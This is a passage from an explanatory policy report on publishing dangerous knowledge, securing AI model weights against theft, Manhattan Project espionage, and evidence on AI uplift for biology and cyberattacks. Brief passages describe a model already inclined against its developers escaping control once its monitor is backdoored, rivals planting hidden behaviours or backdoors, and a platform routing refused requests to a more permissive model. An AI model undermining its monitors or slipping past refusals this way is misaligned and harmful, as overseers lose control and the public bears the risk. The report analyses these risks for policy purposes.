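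Kapoor and colleagues had already accepted this in 2024, but replied that safeguards on closed models also fail, and that a fair comparison uses those safeguards as they perform in practice. The two sides therefore agree about much of the technology but disagree about whether defences outside the model are good enough to make monitoring and refusals unnecessary. The answer probably differs between email fraud and a new virus.

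### When disclosure favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe compare such cases by asking whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. Attackers gain most when they could not have made the discovery themselves but have enough skill to use it. Defenders gain when the knowledge is new to them too, when publication leads more people to work on a remedy, and above all when an effective remedy exists and can spread easily.

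Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to many machines within days. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the same flaw on their own. It therefore makes sense to publish, at least after giving the software's maker time to prepare. Other kinds of knowledge look different on the same questions:

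| What somebody publishes | Available remedy | How the remedy spreads |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or at once on a website |
| A weakness in master-key locks | Replacing the whole lock system | By hand, one building at a time |
| Knowledge of how to make a virus | A vaccine or treatment, if one is possible | Production, then delivery to each person |
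| How to enrich uranium | Almost none, since a centrifuge design does not help anyone build a bunker | Not applicable |

The lock example comes from a real case in 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He came from computer security, where publishing such weaknesses is normal, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Weaknesses in biology are often even harder to fix than those in locks. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV after decades of work. Even the COVID-19 vaccines, which companies developed exceptionally fast, took most of a year to reach their first users, long enough for a virus to spread around the world.

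Shevlane and Dafoe wrote partly because AI researchers were borrowing the habits of computer security. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of its text generator GPT-2, citing the risk of mass-produced fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding it back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that this argument considers only the most capable wrongdoers and ignores the many who could not have done what the students did. The weaknesses that AI-generated text and speech exploit are also hard to patch. For example, criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone relied on people recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up.

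They tentatively conclude that publication harms security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases. This conclusion leaves out every other benefit of publishing, such as faster science and economic growth, and the examples come mostly from fake text and speech. The same reasoning could favour releasing an AI system that finds software flaws, because programmers can patch them. The advantage would be smaller for hospitals and small public agencies, which may lack the staff to install patches promptly.

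### Three disputes over publication

Biologists have argued about actual cases, three of which Lewis and colleagues examine in detail.

In 2001, Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice reported that a modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so critics feared that the paper might help somebody defeat the smallpox vaccine. The Australian government judged publication safer, partly because another group might otherwise create something similar without realising the danger. Some experts later said that publication had helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone was not enough and by encouraging work on smallpox drugs. Other Australian researchers said that anyone in the field could have predicted the result. If so, skilled attackers and defenders learned little from the paper, and it may have mainly affected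 people who would never have thought of the idea.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu began in 2011, when two laboratories reported altered viruses that could spread between mammals. H5N1 does not spread easily between people, but 454 of the 860 human cases confirmed between 2003 and 2018 were fatal. The true death rate is probably lower, since mild cases often go untested. A US advisory board at first opposed full publication, and researchers suspended this kind of work while governments debated it, but both papers eventually appeared. Supporters said the findings would help health agencies recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents said the scientists had created a risk and the published details would make it easier for others to do the same. Lewis and colleagues treat nature as a threat alongside terrorists, and secrecy that hinders terrorists also hinders the people watching for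 a natural pandemic. Lewis and colleagues regard the argument as largely unresolved, and the benefit of publication depends on whether health agencies use the findings to monitor outbreaks.

Botulinum toxin H is the best example in favour of openness. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of this nerve poison that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence from public databases, and the journal agreed because no treatment seemed to exist. Withholding it also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Other laboratories that received samples of the bacterium tested the toxin and found that an existing antitoxin did work, a result published in 2016. Lewis and colleagues infer that secrecy made the risk harder to assess and would probably have delayed a treatment if one had been needed, although nobody has measured the delay. However, the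 correction came from sharing samples with selected laboratories, which is more limited than publishing the sequence.

Lewis and colleagues think the worst outcome of publishing the botulinum toxin work was a new terrorist weapon, because even states have struggled to spread such poisons widely. They would demand much stronger reasons for publishing the mousepox work, because they think the worst outcome there was a vaccine-resistant smallpox epidemic that could threaten civilisation.

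### Rules for disclosure

Lewis and colleagues conclude that a single scale from open to secret is the wrong way to think about these decisions. How dangerous a fact is depends on who might use it, and both openness and secrecy can backfire. For example, when governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan took this as a sign that the weapons were useful and started its own programme.

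They propose three rules:

1. Anticipate hazards before the work begins. A public row over a finished paper advertises the dangerous result.
2. Describe who would benefit and by how much, for both good and bad actors. Uncertainty about the danger is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating it can cost far more than overestimating it, and research that reduces the uncertainty is therefore very valuable.
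3. Disclose in whatever way gives good actors the greatest advantage over bad ones.

The third rule allows many arrangements between full publication and secrecy. A database can check who is requesting a sequence before releasing it, and later proposals for Biosecurity Data Levels develop this idea into graded access controls. Researchers can publish a discovery without pointing out how someone might misuse it, or write in terms that mainly specialists will understand. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest something similar for AI, where a team can release its findings and defensive tools but withhold the trained model or easy-to-use code.

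Checking users slows honest researchers, and a vague paper is harder for other scientists to test. Lewis and colleagues also warn that obscure language and missing practical details may offer less protection as scientific knowledge becomes easier for outsiders to use.

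## The case that strict secrecy fails or does harm

People who agree that a stolen model would be dangerous may still doubt that secrecy is the right remedy. They may think that no company can keep its secrets from a determined major state, or that a company or government that did keep them would cause new harm. These objections are compatible, because a secret may reach a foreign intelligence service and still stay hidden from the public at home.

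### Keeping out a major state

Some people who follow AI security closely think that a leading AI company could keep out most attackers, but see no way to stop the best-resourced states from taking at least its source code. A state can, for example, recruit an employee or plant a flaw in software the company buys. If they are right, only treaties or threats can restrain such states. Others consider this view untested. They doubt that an ordinary technology company could keep a major state out, but think an extraordinary effort might succeed.

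In the comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do?*, a LessWrong post, one participant wanted security good enough that one of China's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal a model's weights within two years. This roughly matches SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. A critic who had worked in formal security replied that nobody could achieve those odds for a file in daily use, and that RAND's list of measures left out many standard spying techniques. The critic also thought that no company would accept the isolation SL5 requires. In the critic's experience, organisations that asked for high assurance usually refused the necessary measures, then adopted much weaker ones and treated them as equivalent. A government could overcome a company's reluctance with money or orders, but neither would help if the protection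 is technically impossible.

*Implications of the AI security gap*, a 2025 post by a member of Apollo Research, gives an example of the technical problem. At SL5, a company may use only software it wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source, but AI researchers rely on many public tools, often maintained by individual hobbyists. If the company writes its own replacements, fewer people will use them, so flaws are more likely to go unnoticed. It may also have to hire many more engineers, any of whom could deliberately insert a flaw.

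Some of the specialists RAND interviewed thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

### Soviet espionage and the atomic bomb

Security staff on the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, tapped telephones and read letters. But they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *Why spy?* (2015). Soviet spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a committed communist, and Ted Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, worked at the laboratory and so didn't need to break in. *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (The Moscow Times, 2019) reports that the role of another spy there, Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for 70 years.

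In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway describes what the Soviet Union learned from spies. In 1941 an agent in London sent Moscow a secret British report that concluded about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. Fuchs later supplied key facts about plutonium, which Soviet scientists could not study because they had none. He also described the implosion design, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the plutonium until it detonates. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, largely copied the one that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

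*Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a Carnegie Quarterly article about Holloway's history of the Soviet programme, gives estimates that Soviet scientists could probably have had a bomb ready in 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one. If the estimates are right, espionage shortened the American monopoly by between a quarter and a half, from what would otherwise have been about five and a half to seven and a half years. Wellerstein thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, because the Soviets did not entirely trust the stolen information and repeated all the work themselves.

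American forecasters also misjudged how long they had. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a 1946 forecast that the Soviets would need five years to build an atomic bomb. In 1948 the physicist Arthur Compton, who was as well informed as anyone, said it would take them until at least 1952 and might take until 1970. The five-year forecast is close to historians' estimate for a Soviet programme without spies, so undetected theft may explain much of the error. An AI company that does not know about a theft could overestimate its lead in the same way.

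The Soviets could not use the stolen designs without nuclear material. In August 1945 their government did not know where it would get uranium. By 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. A Soviet team had also found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, said this saved about a year in building the first experimental reactor. Wellerstein adds that making the nuclear material is most of the work of building a bomb, and that the Soviets had to work out most of that themselves.

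Algorithmic insights resemble the secrets that Fuchs passed on, because the recipient still has to build something with them. Model weights are closer to a finished bomb. A state that stole them would avoid most of the industrial effort that the Soviets had to repeat, and could test them by running the model. Stealing weights could therefore save far more time than stealing a design, although weights are harder to smuggle out.

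Not every rival learned the Manhattan Project's secrets. The British report reached Moscow but apparently not Berlin, and the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, then interned in England, at first doubted the news of Hiroshima. Germany's nuclear scientists were also divided and perhaps not eager to build a bomb, so secrecy was only part of the reason. The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a major state can penetrate a closely guarded programme through its staff, but weaker evidence that every state will succeed or that a theft makes all earlier protection worthless.

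### What successful secrecy could cost

Secrecy can hide a danger from the people who are supposed to deal with it. Stalin reportedly knew about the Manhattan Project long before Harry Truman, the president who decided to use the bomb, was told about it. Legislators could similarly know less about a secretive AI company in their own country than a foreign spy does. If a model did badly in a safety test, the only people who knew might be employees with a financial interest in releasing it.

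Strict security could also concentrate power. *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that if one company soon built AI as capable as people, several rivals would follow within a year. The technology would then spread from poorly secured companies, probably ending in catastrophe, unless the US government started its own project or joined forces with one company, and stopped all the others. On this view, effective secrecy requires most projects to close. The few that remained would have enormous power and little outside scrutiny.

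*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that a state with sole control of superintelligence could use AI surveillance to make a totalitarian regime unshakable. However, weak security would share that power with whichever foreign government or criminal group stole the model, not with the public. Only deliberate release would make the model available to everyone.

Safety research may suffer too. Much of it consists of experiments on the most capable model available, such as trying different training methods or looking for ways to evade monitoring. *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that strict security would limit who can run these experiments and how much data they can take out, since detailed records of a model's internal workings may reveal something about its weights. The author thinks the delays may affect safety research more than work on making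 models more capable, but bases this on experience, not measurements. The author still considers the delays well worth accepting to protect technology that could cause extreme harm.

Finally, rivals that cannot watch each other may assume the worst, even when the other side is far behind or is keeping an agreement. The Soviet case gives this argument mixed support. Fuchs's information showed Moscow that the United States had only a few bombs (nine in 1946 and thirteen in 1947, according to Carnegie Quarterly), not enough to threaten the Soviet Union seriously. Knowing this may have reassured Stalin, but it may also have made him more willing to take a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe.

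The physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, hoping that both countries would treat it as a common threat. Holloway shared this view when he began his history but later abandoned it, concluding that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway. He still thinks telling Stalin might have reduced some of the distrust that followed.

### Deterrence through sabotage

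Hendrycks and colleagues include mutual observation in their plan for avoiding a race to superintelligence. They reason that a state with sole control of such a system could dominate every other state, while a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because they expect retaliation.

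A state would begin with espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues think a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to spy on most companies. The state could then secretly degrade the training of a model, for instance by bribing or blackmailing an employee to tamper with the data. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the building. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, but they would still put large data centres far from cities and have governments say in advance what would provoke each response.

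The plan by Hendrycks and colleagues requires AI projects to remain vulnerable, so they want states to agree not to fortify data centres at all. They compare this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation. Inspections would help states distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve ordinary customers. Moving a large data centre underground could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

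Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want companies to protect their model weights from well-resourced terrorists and from employees who would leak them on principle. They consider it implausible that companies could keep the weights from the most capable states. Doing so could take years, and companies would have to exclude many of their best researchers, since at least a tenth of those at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. They also think that publishing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than having a rival superpower steal it, because terrorists are much more likely than states to use it for a biological attack.

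This distinction is useful, but the lower standard may be harder to meet than it seems. Fuchs was an employee acting on principle, and the Manhattan Project's security staff did not catch him at Los Alamos. A company that could reliably stop someone like him would also have blocked one of the main ways a state could obtain its secrets.

Deterrence also depends on rivals recognising a dangerous project in time. From outside, a data centre training a model to match existing chatbots may look much like one that is close to a breakthrough. Sabotage is also risky. *Implications of the AI security gap* describes an attacker who plants a hidden behaviour in the model that a company uses to monitor a more powerful one. If the powerful model is already inclined to act against its developers, disabling the monitor could cause the loss of control that Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent. Stopping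 a training run is much safer than corrupting a model that people will later use, but an attacker may not be able to predict which an operation will do.

### Security that buys time

Supporters of stronger security do not need to show that it will keep a state out forever. Wellerstein describes a similar dispute in the 1940s, when many scientists argued that the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could work, which Hiroshima had revealed. Better-informed generals, including Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that other countries would still have to rediscover many industrial techniques. Secrecy could make this slower and more expensive, and the expense might deter some countries.

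A thief's doubts about stolen information can add to the delay. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of Stalin's secret police, suspected that early intelligence about the bomb was a trick to make the Soviet Union waste resources. The war also left few resources for the project, and Stalin gave it top priority only after Hiroshima. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI companies exploit such suspicion by announcing that they have hidden backdoors in their weights, whether or not they have.

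The value of a delay depends on what the defender does with it. According to Holloway, the United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years but never developed a clear strategy for using it to win concessions. He found no substantive discussion of the bomb between Washington and Moscow from Hiroshima until June 1946. An AI company that gains a year by improving its security could use that year for safety testing or for making its model more powerful.

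Partial security can also reduce the number of successful thieves. A major state that stole a dangerous model would have its own reasons to keep it from terrorists. Five governments with a copy might be dangerous, but probably less so than if hundreds of criminal groups had one too. This is perhaps the best reply to the argument that we should give up on security because it can't stop top-priority state operations.

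### Security as a condition for agreements

International agreements, which many sceptics would rely on instead of secrecy, may themselves need well-protected model weights. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how countries could check each other's compliance. To verify a limit on how a model is used, inspectors must be able to monitor every running copy. If someone has taken a copy elsewhere, monitoring the original data centre won't show what that copy does. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring it closely. They list protection against theft among the measures countries need to start developing early.

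Their proposal assumes that well-resourced states will try to break the rules, and Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody can keep such attackers out. If so, inspectors could never be sure that they were monitoring every copy. They could still check other limits, such as a ban on very large training runs, by counting chips and examining how data centres use them.

A developer can protect a model's weights without hiding the project. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without seeing any model. For a closer check, Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both countries trust, where an inspector could rerun part of a company's declared work and see whether the results match. Some chips also have a protected area that runs only programs both sides have approved. An evaluator could use it to test a model without copying the weights, and the company would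 not see confidential test questions. The evaluator would also need proof that the company had supplied the same model it gives to customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies.

Many of these methods need years of development. Existing chips may not withstand tampering by a state, and researchers still have trouble measuring what a model can do. Inspections and protected interviews with employees need less new technology, but they require governments to admit foreigners to sites they regard as vital to national security.

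Outside evaluators would reduce the risk that a company hides an alarming result, and inspections could reassure rivals. Both would do less to address concentrated power. An inspector can confirm that a government has kept its model within agreed limits, but this doesn't give anyone else a say in how the government uses it.

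## How much harm biological information enables

A thief can run a stolen AI model as it is, but someone who obtains a pathogen's genome or a laboratory protocol still has to make something with it. Specialists disagree about how hard that is. A leak adds little danger if most people lack the practical skill to use it, and strict controls would then mainly hinder honest researchers. But the same leak could do far more harm if cheaper DNA and better AI are reducing the need for skill.

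### The tacit-knowledge argument

Biologists learn much of their tacit knowledge from colleagues and often cannot put it into words. An experienced researcher may see that the cells in a dish are healthy, for instance, without being able to explain how. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos (2014), in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, found that the term "tacit knowledge" never appeared in six influential policy reports on synthetic biology, a field that tries to make organisms easier to engineer. They think policymakers exaggerated the danger from terrorists by focusing on access to materials and published research and paying too little attention to skill.

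Much of the detailed historical case for this view comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. She interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the former American and Soviet weapons programmes, and fellow scholars particularly praised these interviews in ISSF's *Roundtable 9 3*. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concludes that a programme can gather the right information and experts and still fail, because success also depends on how managers organise the work and whether staff can learn from one another.

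In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main Soviet example is Vector, a virus research centre founded in the 1970s. She says Vector recruited leading virologists and put a famous smallpox expert in charge, but they still needed about five years to learn techniques that civilian laboratories do not use, even with teachers from another Soviet weapons facility. American weapons scientists, who had no such teachers, told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about the organisms they worked with. Skill with one organism also helps little with another, so a group that fails and switches organisms has to start again.

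A stolen file does not provide the team of specialists needed to make a biological weapon. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had earlier tried to make biological weapons. It had money and scientifically trained members, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Ouagrham-Gormley finds that the same organisational problems held back Aum, South Africa's programme and the much larger state programmes. Hiding the work makes these problems worse, since people who must keep a secret cannot freely consult others or share what they learn. Kathleen Vogel, who has also studied weapons programmes, similarly emphasises organisation. As Marris and colleagues summarise the two researchers' work, each stage from research to large-scale production needs different specialists, who have to cooperate.

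This history is good evidence that information was not enough for earlier programmes, but weaker evidence that a modern attacker would face the same limit. The US programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s, both before DNA synthesis became cheap. Both countries also wanted weapons that armed forces could rely on, and scientists who waited twenty years to feel confident were applying a high standard, whereas a terrorist might accept a much less reliable weapon.

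Some people who might do harm already have practical experience. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent them. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the experience that Aum lacked. The case supports the view that practice matters, but the need for practice offers little protection against people who already have it.

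### Viruses made from published sequences

In 2017 news emerged that a team led by the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe has died out in nature. The team used a published genome and mail-order DNA, so it did not need a sample of the virus. Kai Kupferschmidt reported in *Science* that the work cost about $100,000. The horsepox genome has more than 200,000 letters, compared with about 7,500 for the poliovirus that another group built in 2002.

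Governments had long relied on controlling samples. The only declared stocks of smallpox virus, for example, are in two guarded laboratories, one in the United States and one at Vector. The horsepox work showed that guarding samples may not be enough once a genome is public and a company will make the DNA, which is why later proposals focus so heavily on DNA orders.

But Evans's laboratory had worked with poxviruses for many years, so the experiment showed what experts could do without a sample but did not establish whether anyone else could repeat it. This evidence suggests that information has become better at replacing materials than at replacing practical experience.

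Some people also expect practice to matter less. Marris and colleagues quote an article that described synthetic biology as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". A background paper for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, said that online communities were helping tacit knowledge spread and that kits let less skilled people do work that once required experts. The weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker predicted that commercial kits would put the tools of synthetic biology within reach of amateurs.

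The same three researchers had challenged Tucker's prediction in an earlier paper, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*. They thought the prediction described the field's ambitions better than its practice, and that the experience of professional laboratories, student teams and amateur biologists contradicted or at least complicated it. But they wrote in 2014, years before a beginner could photograph a failed experiment and ask an AI model what had gone wrong. Ouagrham-Gormley doubts this changes much. According to a summary by George Mason University (2024), she thinks new tools, including AI, create problems that users need new expertise to solve.

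### Risk as a chain of steps

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) offers a simple model of which attackers matter most. An attacker has to complete N steps to get from an intention to a biological event. More powerful attackers, who have better skills and resources, are more likely to complete each step. This probability follows an S-shaped curve, staying low for weak attackers, then rising steeply and levelling off. Powerful attackers are also rare. Their number follows a power law, so each doubling of power divides the number of attackers by the same factor.

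Let x be an attacker's power, s(x) the chance of passing one step, and k a number that sets how quickly attackers become rarer as power increases. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the likelihood that a successful attacker has power x is proportional to

x^(−k) · s(x)^N

The first part of the formula is larger for weak attackers because there are so many of them. The second is larger for strong attackers, by a factor that grows with the number of steps. In the hypothetical example below, every group tries once. A weak group has a 30 per cent chance of passing each step, and a strong group has a 90 per cent chance.

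| Number of steps | Expected successes among 10,000 weak groups | Expected successes among 10 strong groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 24 | 5.9 |

With ten steps, almost all the danger comes from the strong groups, but with five, the weak groups succeed about four times as often as the strong ones. This agrees with the general result in *Who Should We Fear More* that a powerful attacker is the likely culprit when many steps remain, but weaker attackers quickly become the more likely culprits as steps disappear. Technology that removes steps could therefore change both the amount of danger and who it comes from.

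Help with only some steps can also raise the overall chance of success. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of completing each of ten steps would complete all ten about 0.1 per cent of the time. If a leaked protocol or an AI model raised three of those chances to 90 per cent, the overall chance would be about 0.6 per cent, nearly six times as much. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

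When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest limits attackers most. Suppose nine steps each have a 90 per cent chance of success and the tenth has a 1 per cent chance. The overall chance is then about 0.4 per cent. Perfect help with the nine easy steps would raise it only to 1 per cent, but help that raised the hard step to 10 per cent would bring it to nearly 4 per cent. Lewis and colleagues point out that the hardest missing piece may be tacit knowledge, in which case a leaked document might help with every step except the hardest one.

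In practice, the steps are not independent. A team that lacks basic laboratory skill will probably fail at several steps for the same reason, and a patient team can retry a failed step. The formula also omits the chance that the authorities detect the work. In a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, Montague (2023) argues that a programme able to develop a high-consequence biological weapon leaves large, recognisable traces, so governments should concentrate on intelligence gathering. If so, information that lets an attacker skip a stage of research also removes a chance to detect the work.

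### A trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do biology in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. A randomly chosen 77 had access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

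Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no protocols. They could make unlimited attempts, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
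|---|---|---|
| Core tasks: rate assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: forecast by specialists and experienced forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks: actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells, one of the core tasks: actual result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the trial found no significant difference. With so few successes, it could easily have missed a real difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is strong evidence against the very large effect they had planned for, but a smaller effect remains possible.

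After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that participants with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes no effect, and even a lower chance of success with AI. Other results suggested a benefit. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages tracked, and they succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner.

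The trial gives the tacit-knowledge argument mixed support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows how to handle equipment better than text does. But more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit skill. In another core task, joining pieces of DNA, the AI models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Some failures therefore came from bad information, which a better model could correct. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors.

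The trial by Hong and colleagues cannot show what later models do for novices, or what any model does for trained users, and they warn against using it to estimate the worst case. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which would make a real attempt harder. But they worked only during four-hour sessions and could not ask another person for help. Earlier public studies offer little basis for comparison, since most tested written plans or searches for information, and the few done in laboratories were very small or short.

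### Help for people who already have skills

A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer, ask a better question and carry out good advice. Hong and colleagues suggest this may explain why their results differ from demonstrations in which AI systems sped up experienced researchers' work. Those demonstrations show that AI can help experts with ordinary science, but they do not measure how much more harm a malicious expert could do with AI than with older tools, which is the comparison the marginal-risk test requires.

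Some of the best evidence on biological AI models comes from AI-designed bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King, Driscoll and colleagues used models trained on DNA sequences to propose complete virus genomes. They tested about 300 proposals in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. A mixture of these could infect bacteria that had become resistant to the natural virus, an ability that might one day be useful in medicine.

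Until then, someone stealing biological information could take only what nature or a human researcher had produced. A model that designs working genomes can produce information that no database contains, so restricting access to known dangerous sequences would not be enough. But the team used one of the smallest and best-studied viruses as its template and had the expertise to test hundreds of candidates, about 95 per cent of which failed. The developers of the underlying models had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can design a simple virus, but much weaker evidence that it can design one that causes human disease, and no evidence that a novice could do either.

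### What developers have found

AI companies test their models for dangerous biological abilities and set thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and called this a precaution. In 2026 it treated its strongest models as having reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that they had not reached CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The company also said in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

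A company may treat a threshold as reached because its tests can no longer rule out the danger, so these judgements do not measure how many people could make a weapon. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence on current models is uncertain.

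The same publication describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Much of the work could equally have served medicine. The company says the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat.

The amount of help Claude gave varied widely. In one case, safety filters limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which mainly gave clerical help with planning and data analysis. In another, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had a much stronger model draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Two other projects went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had built its filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these researchers were designing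 new molecules that might become either medicines or poisons.

In the remaining case, a platform served dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. When Claude refused a request, the platform could send it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days. These workarounds limit how much one company's refusals can achieve. They also suggest that skilled researchers find the models useful enough to go to considerable trouble for them, although saving an hour on a grant application is much less help than building a weapon would require.

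Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company can see what users ask but usually not what happens in their laboratories, so its findings are better evidence of interest among trained scientists than of uplift. Outsiders cannot check its account because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

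### Results that would settle the question

The most useful evidence about novices would come from a larger version of the trial by Hong and colleagues, with current models and people who had practised using them. A standard calculation suggests that it would need roughly 300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent success rate. Participants would also have to complete a whole harmless project, including finding the materials. If most people with AI still failed, lack of practical skill would remain the main obstacle. A rise to the 27 per cent that forecasters expected would mean that information could replace much of that skill.

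Trained biologists need a different test, one that measures how far AI extends the skills they already have. Ouagrham-Gormley's account implies that an expert switching to an unfamiliar organism must start almost from scratch. Researchers could give experienced biologists a harmless organism they had never worked with, provide AI to a randomly chosen half, and compare how long each group took to get reliable results. If AI cut months of learning to weeks, the history of Vector would be a poor guide to the future. If it saved time only on reading and writing, the older obstacles would still apply.

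No trial can reproduce a secret state programme. A state can already hire scientists and equip laboratories, so it is more likely than a novice to lack only the design or model it steals. Yet the American and Soviet programmes had these advantages too, and still took years to turn knowledge into weapons. Settling how much stolen information helps a state would take records showing whether a stalled programme moved ahead after obtaining a particular piece of information. Historians had to wait decades for such evidence about the Soviet atomic bomb.

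## Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

A stolen protocol is useful only to someone who can work in a laboratory, but an attack on a computer needs little beyond software. AI may therefore make secrets easier to steal before it makes them easier to use. Defenders can use the same AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, every secret on a networked computer needs more protection, even if the secret is no more dangerous than before. Organisations may find higher security demands easier to meet if defenders benefit more.

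Researchers call this comparison the offence-defence balance, a term from the study of war. It can refer to the relative cost of attacking and defending, the damage attacks cause, or how difficult they are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that asking which side has the advantage is probably not very useful, since the aim is to push the balance towards defence either way. But a company setting a security budget still needs to know which way the balance is moving.

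### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. One of their examples is zero days, software flaws that the software's makers and users don't know about. Both sides search for flaws, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker gains a zero day only by finding one the defender missed.

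Suppose the software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If they search independently, the expected number of zero days is

A · (N − D) / N

provided that neither A nor D is larger than N. While both sides find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the attacker can use almost everything it discovers. As both improve, the defender eventually finds nearly all the flaws and leaves the attacker with very little. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

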